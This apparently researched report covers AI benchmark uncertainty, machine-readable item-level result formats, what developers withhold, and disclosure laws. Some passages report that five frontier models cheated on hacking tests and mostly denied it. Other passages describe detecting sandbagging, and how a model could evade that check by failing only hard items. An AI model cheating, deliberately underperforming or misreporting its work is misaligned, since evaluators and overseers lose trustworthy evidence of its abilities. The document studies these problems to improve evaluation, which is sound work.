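Errors in the benchmark can be much larger than the sampling error. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), physicists examined questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to the grader or the question. One grader marked P/(3√6) wrong because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

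Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review, which also cut the set from 202 questions to 116. An ordinary 95% interval for the first score would have been about ±7 points. Sol averaged about 96 correct answers before the review and 91 after, so its score rose because there were fewer questions. On PHYBench, by contrast, Sol went from about 27 correct answers out of 100 to about 79 out of 87, mainly because of better grading.

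The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. On four of the six benchmarks, including these two, the physicists reviewed only questions where the grader had marked all of Sol's attempts wrong. They would have missed any wrong answers the grader had accepted, and any flawed questions that Sol happened to get "right".

### Is a benchmark a sample?

Miller's formulas assume that someone drew the items at random from a larger pool, which is rarely true. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose items. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. A sceptic could argue that the 500 items are the whole test, with no larger pool for an interval to describe.

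Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, deal with this by defining two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on these particular items, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar items. For benchmark accuracy, the only sampling uncertainty comes from variation between runs, and V drops out of the formula. The 95% margins for the 500-item example are:

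| Runs | Same 500 items | Similar items |
|---|---|---|
| One | ±2.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| Five | ±1.2 points | ±2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.1 points |

Treating five runs as 2,500 separate answers gives ±1.6 points, which is wrong for both purposes.

An outsider needs the first column to judge a rerun and the second to judge an independent replication. If the developer and an outsider each run the same 500 items five times, then 95% of the time their averages should differ by less than about 1.8 points. If the outsider writes 500 new items of the same kind, a difference of up to 3.5 points would not be surprising.

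The sceptic's view suits some tests. Wang cites famous open problems, where the goal is to solve that particular problem, and a driving theory test with published questions. For most benchmarks, though, customers and governments care about tasks that aren't on the test, so the wider interval is the right one. It is only a minimum, because it allows for luck in the choice of items but not for systematic differences between those items and real work.

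Evidence can look stronger than it is when uncertainty about a model's score on a fixed set of tasks is confused with uncertainty about its ability in general. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, and about 36 to detect a one-point gain. Those numbers are consistent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, with no allowance for the choice of tasks. Nine runs could therefore show that a model is better on those 500 tasks, but not that it is better at fixing software in general.

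Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for reporting intervals that cover only variation between runs. They leave out uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which could be large with so few tasks. The current leaderboard requires at least five public trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), so outsiders can calculate an interval that covers both.

Human comparison scores have sampling error too. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares models with people on 37 reasoning questions. Its best estimate was that GPT-5 performed at the 98th percentile of humans. After allowing for the choice of questions, variation between runs and the small sample of five people, the researchers were 95% confident only that GPT-5 was at the 86th percentile or higher. The people and the questions contributed about equally to the uncertainty, and the runs contributed less.

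Evaluators who have results from many models can narrow the uncertainty interval for a model's score on similar questions. Keller and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and the ability of each of 22 language models. NIST reports that this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

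### How often published results include an interval

Few benchmark papers report any uncertainty. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of 445 benchmark papers published between 2018 and 2024 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some fields report it much more often. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) covers papers on AI for networks of linked data, and found that the share giving standard deviations for more than 30% of their results rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since. This rise shows that a field's reporting habits can change within five years, although a standard deviation is not a confidence interval.

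*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that AI companies have recently started to include more error bars, but that these nearly always show one standard error rather than a 95% interval.

### What to print beside each score

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for AI tools that write software, requires an interval and its confidence level for every main result, plus a measure of stability such as the standard deviation. A system card needs a few more figures because it also compares models and often relies on AI graders:

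- the score and what it measures, such as single-attempt accuracy or pass@5
- the number of items, and the number of groups if some items are related
- the number of runs, including any left out of the score, and the standard deviation between them
- a 95% interval, with its method and whether it applies to the same items or to similar ones
- for every claim that one model beats another, the difference and its paired interval
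- for an AI grader, how many answers people checked and how many errors they found in each direction

For the 500-item example, a card can report the first four details briefly: "Single-attempt accuracy was 80.0% on 500 unrelated items. We ran the evaluation five times and left out no runs, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across runs. The 95% interval for accuracy on similar items, calculated from item averages, is 77.5% to 82.5%."

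## Publishing results question by question in machine-readable files

A developer can summarize an evaluation with a score, its interval and the number of runs, but an outsider needs the individual results to check those figures. Results are most useful in a machine-readable format, which a program can load without interpreting a picture or prose. Many evaluation projects use JSON, a text format that labels every value. In the related JSONL format, each line is a separate record, so a file can have one line for each answer.

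### Five layers of a release

| Layer | Contents | Checks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Table of scores | Scores as numbers, with the items and runs behind them | No full check, though readers can spot some impossible scores |
| Settings file | Model version, scaffold, effort, limits and grader | Rerun, if the outsider also has the model, the items and the test code |
| Item-level results | Outcome of every item in every run | Recalculation |
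| Transcripts | Everything the model wrote and did during the test | Recalculation with new grades |
| Analysis code | Program that turns the outcomes into published scores | Exact recalculation from the item-level results, including weights and exclusions |

Independent replication depends least on these files, but outsiders can use a settings file to keep the test conditions the same and transcripts to see what kind of work the original items involved.

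The layers differ greatly in size. Item-level results for the earlier 500-item example fit in a small file. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a single evaluation of AI research ability that generated almost 13 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words, which would take about 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The text would still fit in a file of about 50 megabytes, so even transcripts this long are easy to publish.

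Analysis code matters most when a score is more than a simple average. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. When METR published its first estimates in March 2025, it released the outcomes of individual attempts and the code that turned them into time horizons. The code fits a curve to the successes and failures, which has the form

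P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and b = 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR also gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. An outsider with the outcomes but not the weights would calculate a different horizon. With both, the outsider can remove a suspect task and see how much the horizon changes. METR keeps many of the tasks private, so its release shows that an evaluator can publish outcomes without publishing the questions.

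### Ten rows and four scores

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for AI test results. The invented record below uses a shortened version of that format to describe one answer to one question.

```json
{
  "evaluation_id": "demo-arithmetic/example-lab/model-x/1796083200",
  "model_id": "example-lab/model-x",
  "sample_id": "q2",
  "interaction_type": "single_turn",
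  "input": {"raw": "What is 15% of 80?", "reference": "12"},
  "output": {"raw": "15% of 80 is 12."},
  "evaluation": {"score": 1.0, "is_correct": true},
  "error": null,
  "metadata": {"run": 1}
}
```

The long number in the first line is a date, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. "Reference" is the answer key. The error field is empty here, but it can record a refusal, a timeout or a software failure.

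If the benchmark has five items and the developer does two runs, the full file has ten such records. A program can arrange them like this:

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | Right | Right |
| q2 | Right | Wrong |
| q3 | Right | Right |
| q4 | Refused | Refused |
| q5 | Wrong | Right |

The reader first checks that all ten rows are present, because a missing row could be an item that the developer quietly dropped. Dividing the total score by the number of rows gives a single-attempt accuracy of 6/10, or 60%. Leaving out the refusals gives 6/8, or 75%. If an item counts as solved when either run succeeds, the score is 4/5, or 80%, and if both runs must succeed, it is 2/5, or 40%.

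A reader who finds "75% accuracy" in the system card can therefore work out that the developer probably excluded the refusals, but only because the file marks them as refusals. If the developer had recorded them as zeros, the reader would see four wrong answers and could not explain the 75%.

Readers can also use the model's answers to check the grading. If the grader had wrongly rejected the answer "twelve", a reader could correct the grade and recalculate the score.

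### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

EvalEval, a coalition of evaluation researchers, runs the Every Eval Ever database and built Evaluation Cards, which takes its test results from that database. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the format, and about 110 more commented informally. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results. About 71% came through alphaXiv, a website for research papers, so most are presumably scores copied from papers rather than logs of tests.

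Each main record describes one evaluation of one model. Its most important parts are:

| Part | What it holds | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `source_metadata` | Who supplied the result, whether it comes from a document or a test log, and whether the evaluator developed the model | Yes |
| `eval_library` | Test software and its version | Yes |
| `model_info` | Model and developer, with the service or software that ran the model if known | Yes |
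| `evaluation_results` | Dataset, definition of the metric, and score | Yes |
| `generation_config` | Temperature, output limit, tools and other settings for each result | No |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | Location of the item-level file, its number of rows, and a checksum that reveals whether anyone has altered it | No |

Defining the metric in the file prevents some bad comparisons. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text, which some programs count in tokens and others in words. For a small model called Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 with tokens and 8.79 with words from the same predictions. For another, OPT-6.7B, they got 10.86 and 12.29. Llama's perplexity is therefore about half of OPT's when length is counted in tokens and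 72% of it when length is counted in words. A spreadsheet column headed "perplexity" would not show which method produced each number.

Settings and item-level results are optional, so a score with neither can enter the database. Batzner and colleagues made them optional because a strict format would exclude most existing results. The database therefore has the same gaps as its sources. For example, over 98% of its results don't identify the service that ran the model.

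The item-level format covers single answers, conversations and agents. For agents, it can hold every message and tool call, so the transcript and the grade can be in the same file. It can also record the tokens used and the time taken for each item, which would let readers see how many attempts ended at a limit.

When someone submits a record, a program checks that the required fields are present, each value is of the right type, and any linked files exist. It also warns about likely duplicates. The program cannot verify that the score is right, so a mistyped score could pass.

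Nobody can edit a record after EvalEval accepts it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays in the database with a link to its replacement. EvalEval also keeps withdrawn records, with a short reason for each withdrawal. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra had no such system when the company changed a reported rate of false statements and then changed it back. With one, readers would have had three dated records and an explanation of each change.

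### From test logs to shared records

Few developers would type all this by hand. Batzner and colleagues therefore wrote converters for the logs of three popular testing programs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, makes Inspect, one of the three. An Inspect log contains the task, dataset, model, software versions, settings, scaffold steps, overall scores and a full trace of every item. According to *inspect ai.log*, part of Inspect's reference guide, a program can select logs by their headers, which leave out the item-by-item data. An outsider could use this to find every test of one model in a release of several thousand logs.

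HELM, from Stanford University, spreads the same kind of information over up to five files, which the converter has to combine. The third program, lm-eval-harness, saves answers to individual items only if the evaluator turns that option on, and no converter can recover them otherwise. Even when the answers are saved, the person converting the log must ask for them.

The converters can also introduce errors. If an lm-eval-harness log has no numeric score for an item, the converter records a score of 0 and marks the answer incorrect. Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 items right and ten others have no score because the grader crashed. The developer might report 400/490, or 81.6%, while the converted file would give 400/500, or 80.0%. A reader could mistake the difference for an error by the developer.

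The HELM and Inspect converters can also regrade an answer. If they don't find the expected score, they compare the model's answer with the answer key, so the converted file may contain a grade that the original grader never gave. Developers can avoid both problems by publishing the original log next to the converted file.

*How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, September 2026) presents the two organisations' joint work. Their tools fit together well because an evaluator who uses Inspect already has nearly everything a full Every Eval Ever record needs.

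### Names for models and tests

A program can combine results from several sources only if it recognises when two names refer to the same thing. In Batzner and colleagues' list of the 25 most-tested models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has 604. "Gemini-2.5-Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro" also appear separately. The database's total of 22,235 models is therefore too high, and finding out by how much would require matching all the names.

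Merging model names can also erase the record of which version was tested. A developer may use a general name such as "gpt-4" for whichever version is current, while "gpt-4-0613" is one fixed version. The Inspect converter can get a more specific name from the answers themselves, which turns "gpt-4o-mini" into the dated version "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18".

Benchmark names are just as ambiguous. For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues replace the single name with a path of up to five levels:

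1. Family, a group of related benchmarks
2. Composite, a collection that someone reports together, such as an index
3. Benchmark, one test with its own dataset and scoring method
4. Split, a part of the benchmark, such as the algebra questions
5. Metric, the scoring rule

One example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The full path of this result is the MATH family, the Artificial Analysis collection, the MATH-500 benchmark, its "advanced-math" split and accuracy. The claim therefore concerns a 500-problem version of the test. If GPT-5 was scored once on each of the 500 problems, it missed three.

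Records in the Every Eval Ever database show why the split matters. In April 2025, an outside evaluator tested 11 models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. The scores are 0, 0.0385 and 0.1154, which match zero, one and three correct answers out of 26. GAIA's public set has 165 questions, 26 of them at the hardest level, so the evaluator probably used only those 26. The records' main fields name the test only as "GAIA". A reader who compared these scores with results on all 165 questions would badly underestimate the models.

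The path identifies the test but not the conditions, so readers still have to check the settings. For example, ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort would have the same path, although the scaffolds differed. When two parties report different scores for the same model and benchmark, EvalEval displays both. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because the two evaluators used different testing programs.

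EvalEval's *Review summary* lists two more problems with names that reviewers pointed out. An average over a whole collection looks like a score on one benchmark, so a program that averages everything would count some results twice. Each record also names a single model, but in products like GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, more than one model may answer. EvalEval plans to support such systems in a later version. Until then, an evaluator could note in each item's metadata which model answered.

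Test items need stable identifiers too, because a benchmark's maintainers may renumber the questions. Every Eval Ever can give each item a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the question and its answer key. If two files contain the same hash, both models were given the same question. If the maintainers correct an answer key, the hash changes, so readers can tell that the grades may not be comparable.

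### What item-level results have revealed

Batzner and colleagues tested the format by rerunning three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and comparing their results with the official ones, question by question. On one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the official and new runs had no questions in common. Both runs had used the same procedure to select questions, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the procedure selected different questions. Average scores alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

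HELM officially scored Pythia, a family of small open models, at zero on a reasoning benchmark because the recorded answers were empty. In the rerun, Pythia produced answers and scored low, but above zero. The official zero therefore reflected a fault in serving the model. The error was small because Pythia was bad at the task, but the same fault could have turned a stronger model's high score into zero.

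On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two sets of scores agreed for about 92% of items. Batzner and colleagues consider this consistent with randomness in the models' answers. But high agreement is weak evidence of a faithful rerun if the model is usually wrong. Two unrelated runs that each get a random 5% of items right would agree on about 90% of all items.

These explanations did not account for some smaller disagreements. Item-level results can show where two runs differ, but the cause may be a setting that nobody recorded.

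Results from many models on the same items allow another kind of check. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates how difficult each item is and how able each test-taker is. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model of ability 2 has a 98% chance on an easy item of difficulty −2 and a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 2.

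Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this approach to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They report that it can detect simple forms of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. A model that fails many easy items but solves hard ones stands out, even if its average looks normal. A cleverer model could fail only the hard items and look like a weaker one, so a normal pattern doesn't prove that a model tried its best.

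Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could also detect when a company had changed the model behind an online service. This would help in cases like Claude Fable 5's return from suspension. An outsider with item-level results from before the suspension could look for changes in the pattern of answers as well as in the average score. Such checks can be cheap, because about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate the score on several of the benchmarks, cutting the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

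Item-level results also let readers distinguish questions a model couldn't answer from those it refused to answer. OpenAI published two scores for some of GPT-6 Astra's biology tests, one counting refusals as wrong and one counting them as right. For most benchmarks in most system cards, readers would need the individual outcomes to calculate the score that counts refusals as right.

### What transcripts have revealed

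A row marked "right" doesn't show how the model reached the answer. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that AISI tested five of the most advanced models for cheating on hacking tasks and that all five did. Most would not admit it when asked. An evaluator therefore can't rely on the model's own account and needs a record of its actions. NIST's findings about Cybench came from such records.

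Knowing that every model cheated isn't enough for readers to work out how much the scores changed. If a model cheats on two of 100 tasks, its score is at most two points too high, but if it cheats on 30, the score may be meaningless. Item-level results that mark the suspect attempts would let readers calculate the score with and without them.

Transcripts can also show what a test really measures. In the evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens, the AI agents were supposed to do research. Pilditch and colleagues divided the work into phases and found that the agents spent most of it on practical operations and writing the paper, with little sign of a sustained stage of coming up with hypotheses. A high score on such a test would be better evidence of an ability to carry out a project than of an ability to generate ideas. This was one demonstration, though, and agents in other research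 tests may behave differently.

*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (AISI, 2025) explains that AISI's tests produce thousands of transcripts, so its staff need software to help read them. Transect, a program by Pilditch and colleagues, has an AI model label each part of a transcript and links every label to the passage behind it. The labels depend on choices such as which AI model does the labelling and which categories it can use, so two evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same transcript. To let others check a claim such as "the model cheated on 3% of tasks", a developer should publish those choices and at least some of the labelled passages.

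Cost records can also change a ranking based on accuracy alone. On CocoaBench, a benchmark for agents, the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4, but Codex was cheaper and faster. On another benchmark, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Code was cheaper than a rival scaffold with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it was more accurate with one model and less accurate with the other. A table that gave only each model's best score would omit these differences.

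### Costs and competing formats

Sharing results can save a lot of money, though the amount is uncertain. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating about 230,000 results in their database would cost between $4,140 and $368,000, depending on the model's price and whether an AI grades the answers. They assume 1,000 questions per benchmark, with only about 100 tokens in each question and 20 in each answer, and consider the result a large underestimate. Recent prices support this view, since ARC Prize's twelve results for GPT-6 Astra alone cost nearly as much as the highest estimate for the whole database.

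The developer has already paid for its tests, so publishing the results costs little extra if the software saved them. The larger cost is staff time to check the files for private information and answer questions about them. Public test code also needs maintenance. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes what it takes to run a public collection of AI tests, including managing outside contributors and checking the quality of each test. It concludes that this work goes beyond ordinary software development. If a developer releases its code and never updates it, nobody may be able to run it two years later.

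A developer could end up preparing the same results three times, once each for Every Eval Ever, OpenEval and Hugging Face. OpenEval, a competing public collection of item-level results, has its own format, converters and program for checking submissions. EvalEval encourages developers who have submitted results to Every Eval Ever to post them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data.

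Several formats can coexist if programs can convert one into another without losing anything. Conversion is easy for a score and harder for details that only one format includes. If a format had no field for errors, a refusal might be recorded as an ordinary wrong answer, and converting the file back would not recover the refusal. Batzner and colleagues are working with two similar projects to bring their results into one database. A system card's format matters less than whether it includes the items, runs, outcomes and settings, because others can write a converter later.

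### Valid files from faulty tests

A correctly formatted file can still describe a bad test. HELM's records of Pythia's empty answers were valid, each with a question, an answer field and a score of zero. Readers can't tell from Every Eval Ever whether a developer submitted only its best run, because the database has no record of runs that weren't submitted.

Many of the recorded grades in the physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues reviewed were wrong, yet someone who recalculated the scores from those grades would have got exactly the published figures. In a file of outcomes alone, a correct formula that the grader rejected looks the same as a wrong answer. To find the mistakes, the physicists needed the questions, the model's answers and the answer key, the material that a developer with a private benchmark has the most reason to keep secret.

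## What developers withhold, and who can check or require disclosure

Developers can have good reasons to keep test material private. Later models may memorise published questions, some details could help an attacker or a competitor, and preparing material for publication takes time. But each reason applies to only part of a test record. For example, a developer may be right to withhold its questions but have no reason to withhold how many it used.

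### Questions that end up in training data

Researchers call it contamination when test questions end up in a model's training data. Some evaluators add a canary string, an unusual run of characters, to their test files so that developers can find and exclude them. But the string doesn't help if someone copies a question to another page without it.

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the answers and gets a share p of the other questions right. Its score is then

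score = m + (1 − m) × p

The model in the earlier example scored 80% on a published benchmark and 68% on a new one. If the new questions were equally hard, memorising 37.5% of the published benchmark's answers would explain the whole gap.

Even descriptions of tasks can help a developer prepare for a test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's time horizon estimates used only six samples in the range from two to four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on such contests. But the same descriptions showed outsiders that the estimates relied on very few tasks in that range, which anyone using them should know.

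ISED's answer is to hold back a large proportion of each test and use the private questions as a control. Suppose a developer publishes a random 100 of its 500 questions, and a later model scores 88% on those and 80% on the other 400. The margin of error for that gap is about 7.5 points, so the 8-point gap suggests contamination. With only 25 public questions, the margin would be about 13 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

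Keeping a test secret also protects it only partly. An outsider who runs a private test on a company's servers has to send the company every question, so the test stays private only if the company doesn't keep the questions or train on them.

### Details that could help an attacker

Tests of biological and hacking ability may contain working instructions, because evaluators may need detailed questions with correct answers to measure whether a model can help build a weapon. Tests of a model's safeguards carry a similar risk, because readers could use a full record of successful attacks to repeat them. McCaslin and colleagues add that a report can do harm just by drawing attention to a dangerous idea.

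ISED recommends that evaluators keep such questions private but explain how they created and validated them, and perhaps write harmless examples of the same kind. It also recommends that they consider what readers could infer from the material they do publish. A file of outcomes that labels each question by topic might show which steps of making a weapon a model can already help with. The developer could remove the labels and still publish the outcomes.

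### Commercial secrets and staff time

Transcripts can reveal how a company's scaffold works. A competitor could also train its own model to imitate the reasoning in them, a technique called distillation. Sato said that METR left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning when it published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

Developers have less reason to withhold final answers than hidden reasoning, because a competitor that buys access to the model can usually generate as many answers as it likes. A developer can therefore publish the answers and remove the reasoning. However, the reasoning sometimes shows that a model suspected it was being tested, and outsiders would not see this.

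Sharing methods can also help safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly through publication, because sharing them privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Cotra, who works with METR, finds that current system cards are often too vague for another company to copy what works. Her argument applies to safety methods and is much weaker for methods that only make models more capable.

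Developers also write system cards under severe time pressure, often with several teams running tests in the weeks before a launch. Few people read the existing cards in full, so a developer might reasonably doubt that another hundred pages would help. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a common standard saves time by settling what to include. A program can also check a results file, so the file can be useful even if few people read it.

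Developers could disclose some missing details in a single sentence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what Anthropic asked its staff in a productivity survey and how long they spent answering. Neither detail would help an attacker or reveal how Anthropic trains its models.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding |
|---|---|
| Contamination | Questions, answer keys, and transcripts that contain them |
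| Danger | Questions and answers about weapons, attack prompts, revealing topic labels, and some details of how testers drew out the model's best performance |
| Competition | Private scaffold code, hidden reasoning, and details of training and computing power |
| Staff time | Long explanations and anything the testing software didn't save |

For an ordinary benchmark, none of these reasons justifies withholding the number of items and runs, the intervals, the token limits, the count of refusals, or each item's outcome under a coded identifier. A row might read "K7Q2, run 3, refused", which reveals nothing about the question. The codes should be random. If the developer calculated them from the text, someone who guessed the wording of a short question could confirm the guess. If the developer keeps the same codes for its next model, readers can calculate a paired interval for the improvement.

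### Samples, delays and controlled access

A developer can publish a few questions and keep the rest private, as Reed and colleagues suggested in their 2025 audit. The sample should be random, because a developer that chooses its own examples will pick clear ones. It should also be large enough to reveal faults. If 10% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, a random sample of five has a 41% chance of including at least one faulty question, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance.

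Another option is to publish the questions after the benchmark is retired, as exam boards do with old papers. This avoids contamination while the benchmark is in use and lets outsiders find errors in the answer key. But it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and instructions for making a weapon would still be dangerous to publish.

Controlled access is common for patient records. On platforms such as Vivli, which holds clinical trial data, researchers submit a plan, sign an agreement and can then work on the records in a secure system. An AI developer could similarly let approved researchers regrade a model's answers. ISED suggests sharing more with trusted bodies such as governments than with the public, and sometimes more still with the developer whose model has a weakness.

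But sharing withheld information with more people increases the risk of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In the other, someone tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

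If even controlled access is too risky, an outside body can inspect the material and publish a statement about it, a process called attestation. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for details too sensitive to publish and want the statement included in the system card. For a benchmark, the outside body could recalculate the score from the private file and regrade 100 randomly chosen answers. If it found no grading mistakes, the grader's error rate would probably be below 3%.

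Attestation works best if the outside body can tell that the developer hasn't swapped the questions. Before testing, the developer could publish a hash of the complete test, with a long random number added to prevent guessing. The outside body could later recompute the hash from the private files and check that it matches.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's recent work with Anthropic shows that an outside body can learn much in private that may never reach the public. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would instead give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Six METR employees received company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six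 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

METR's earlier reviews relied on less information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and supplied further evidence in writing and conversation. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing.

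In May, one of these reviews (METR, 2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and framing of the report's survey on how staff used AI, and the lack of detail in its questions. Readers of the public report could see only a summary of the survey results.

In the next assessment, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, it reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, training measurements and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it could check Anthropic's analysis of their scores but not rerun the tests. It took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as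 Fast* (2026).

METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

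This difference affected a safety judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. An outsider with only the public report could hardly have reached that view.

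METR's estimate of the speed-up depends on several choices. Its main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Readers could try these alternatives themselves if they had the scores and dates for every model.

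The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

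For unreleased models, the commercial argument for withholding information extends even to scores and dates, because a competitor might learn something from the pace of progress. There is also some safety argument for withholding details if they would speed up other companies. But the case for withholding is much stronger for this subject than for most. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

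A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4 but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent the company from showing it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11. His argument applies to most of the secrets discussed here, since few would lose their value if one more trusted body saw them.

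### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a voluntary way to comply. Meta declined to sign the Code. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

For the most capable models, signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on serious risks. The report includes evaluation results and, for each relevant evaluation, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can request more. The public gets only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information from them. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers.

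California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They can publish all of this in a system card. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally.

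Under SB 53, companies can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. They must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule is useful, but it doesn't cover information that a company never included. For example, a company that leaves the number of test items out of its summary hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission.

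New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to resemble California's law, but companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

| Rule | Public | Regulator only | Data for recalculating scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of safety plans and risk reports, where necessary | Full risk reports with samples from evaluations | No public duty, though the AI Office can request more samples |
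| California's SB 53 | Safety plan, and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | Largely the same, with faster incident reports | Not required |

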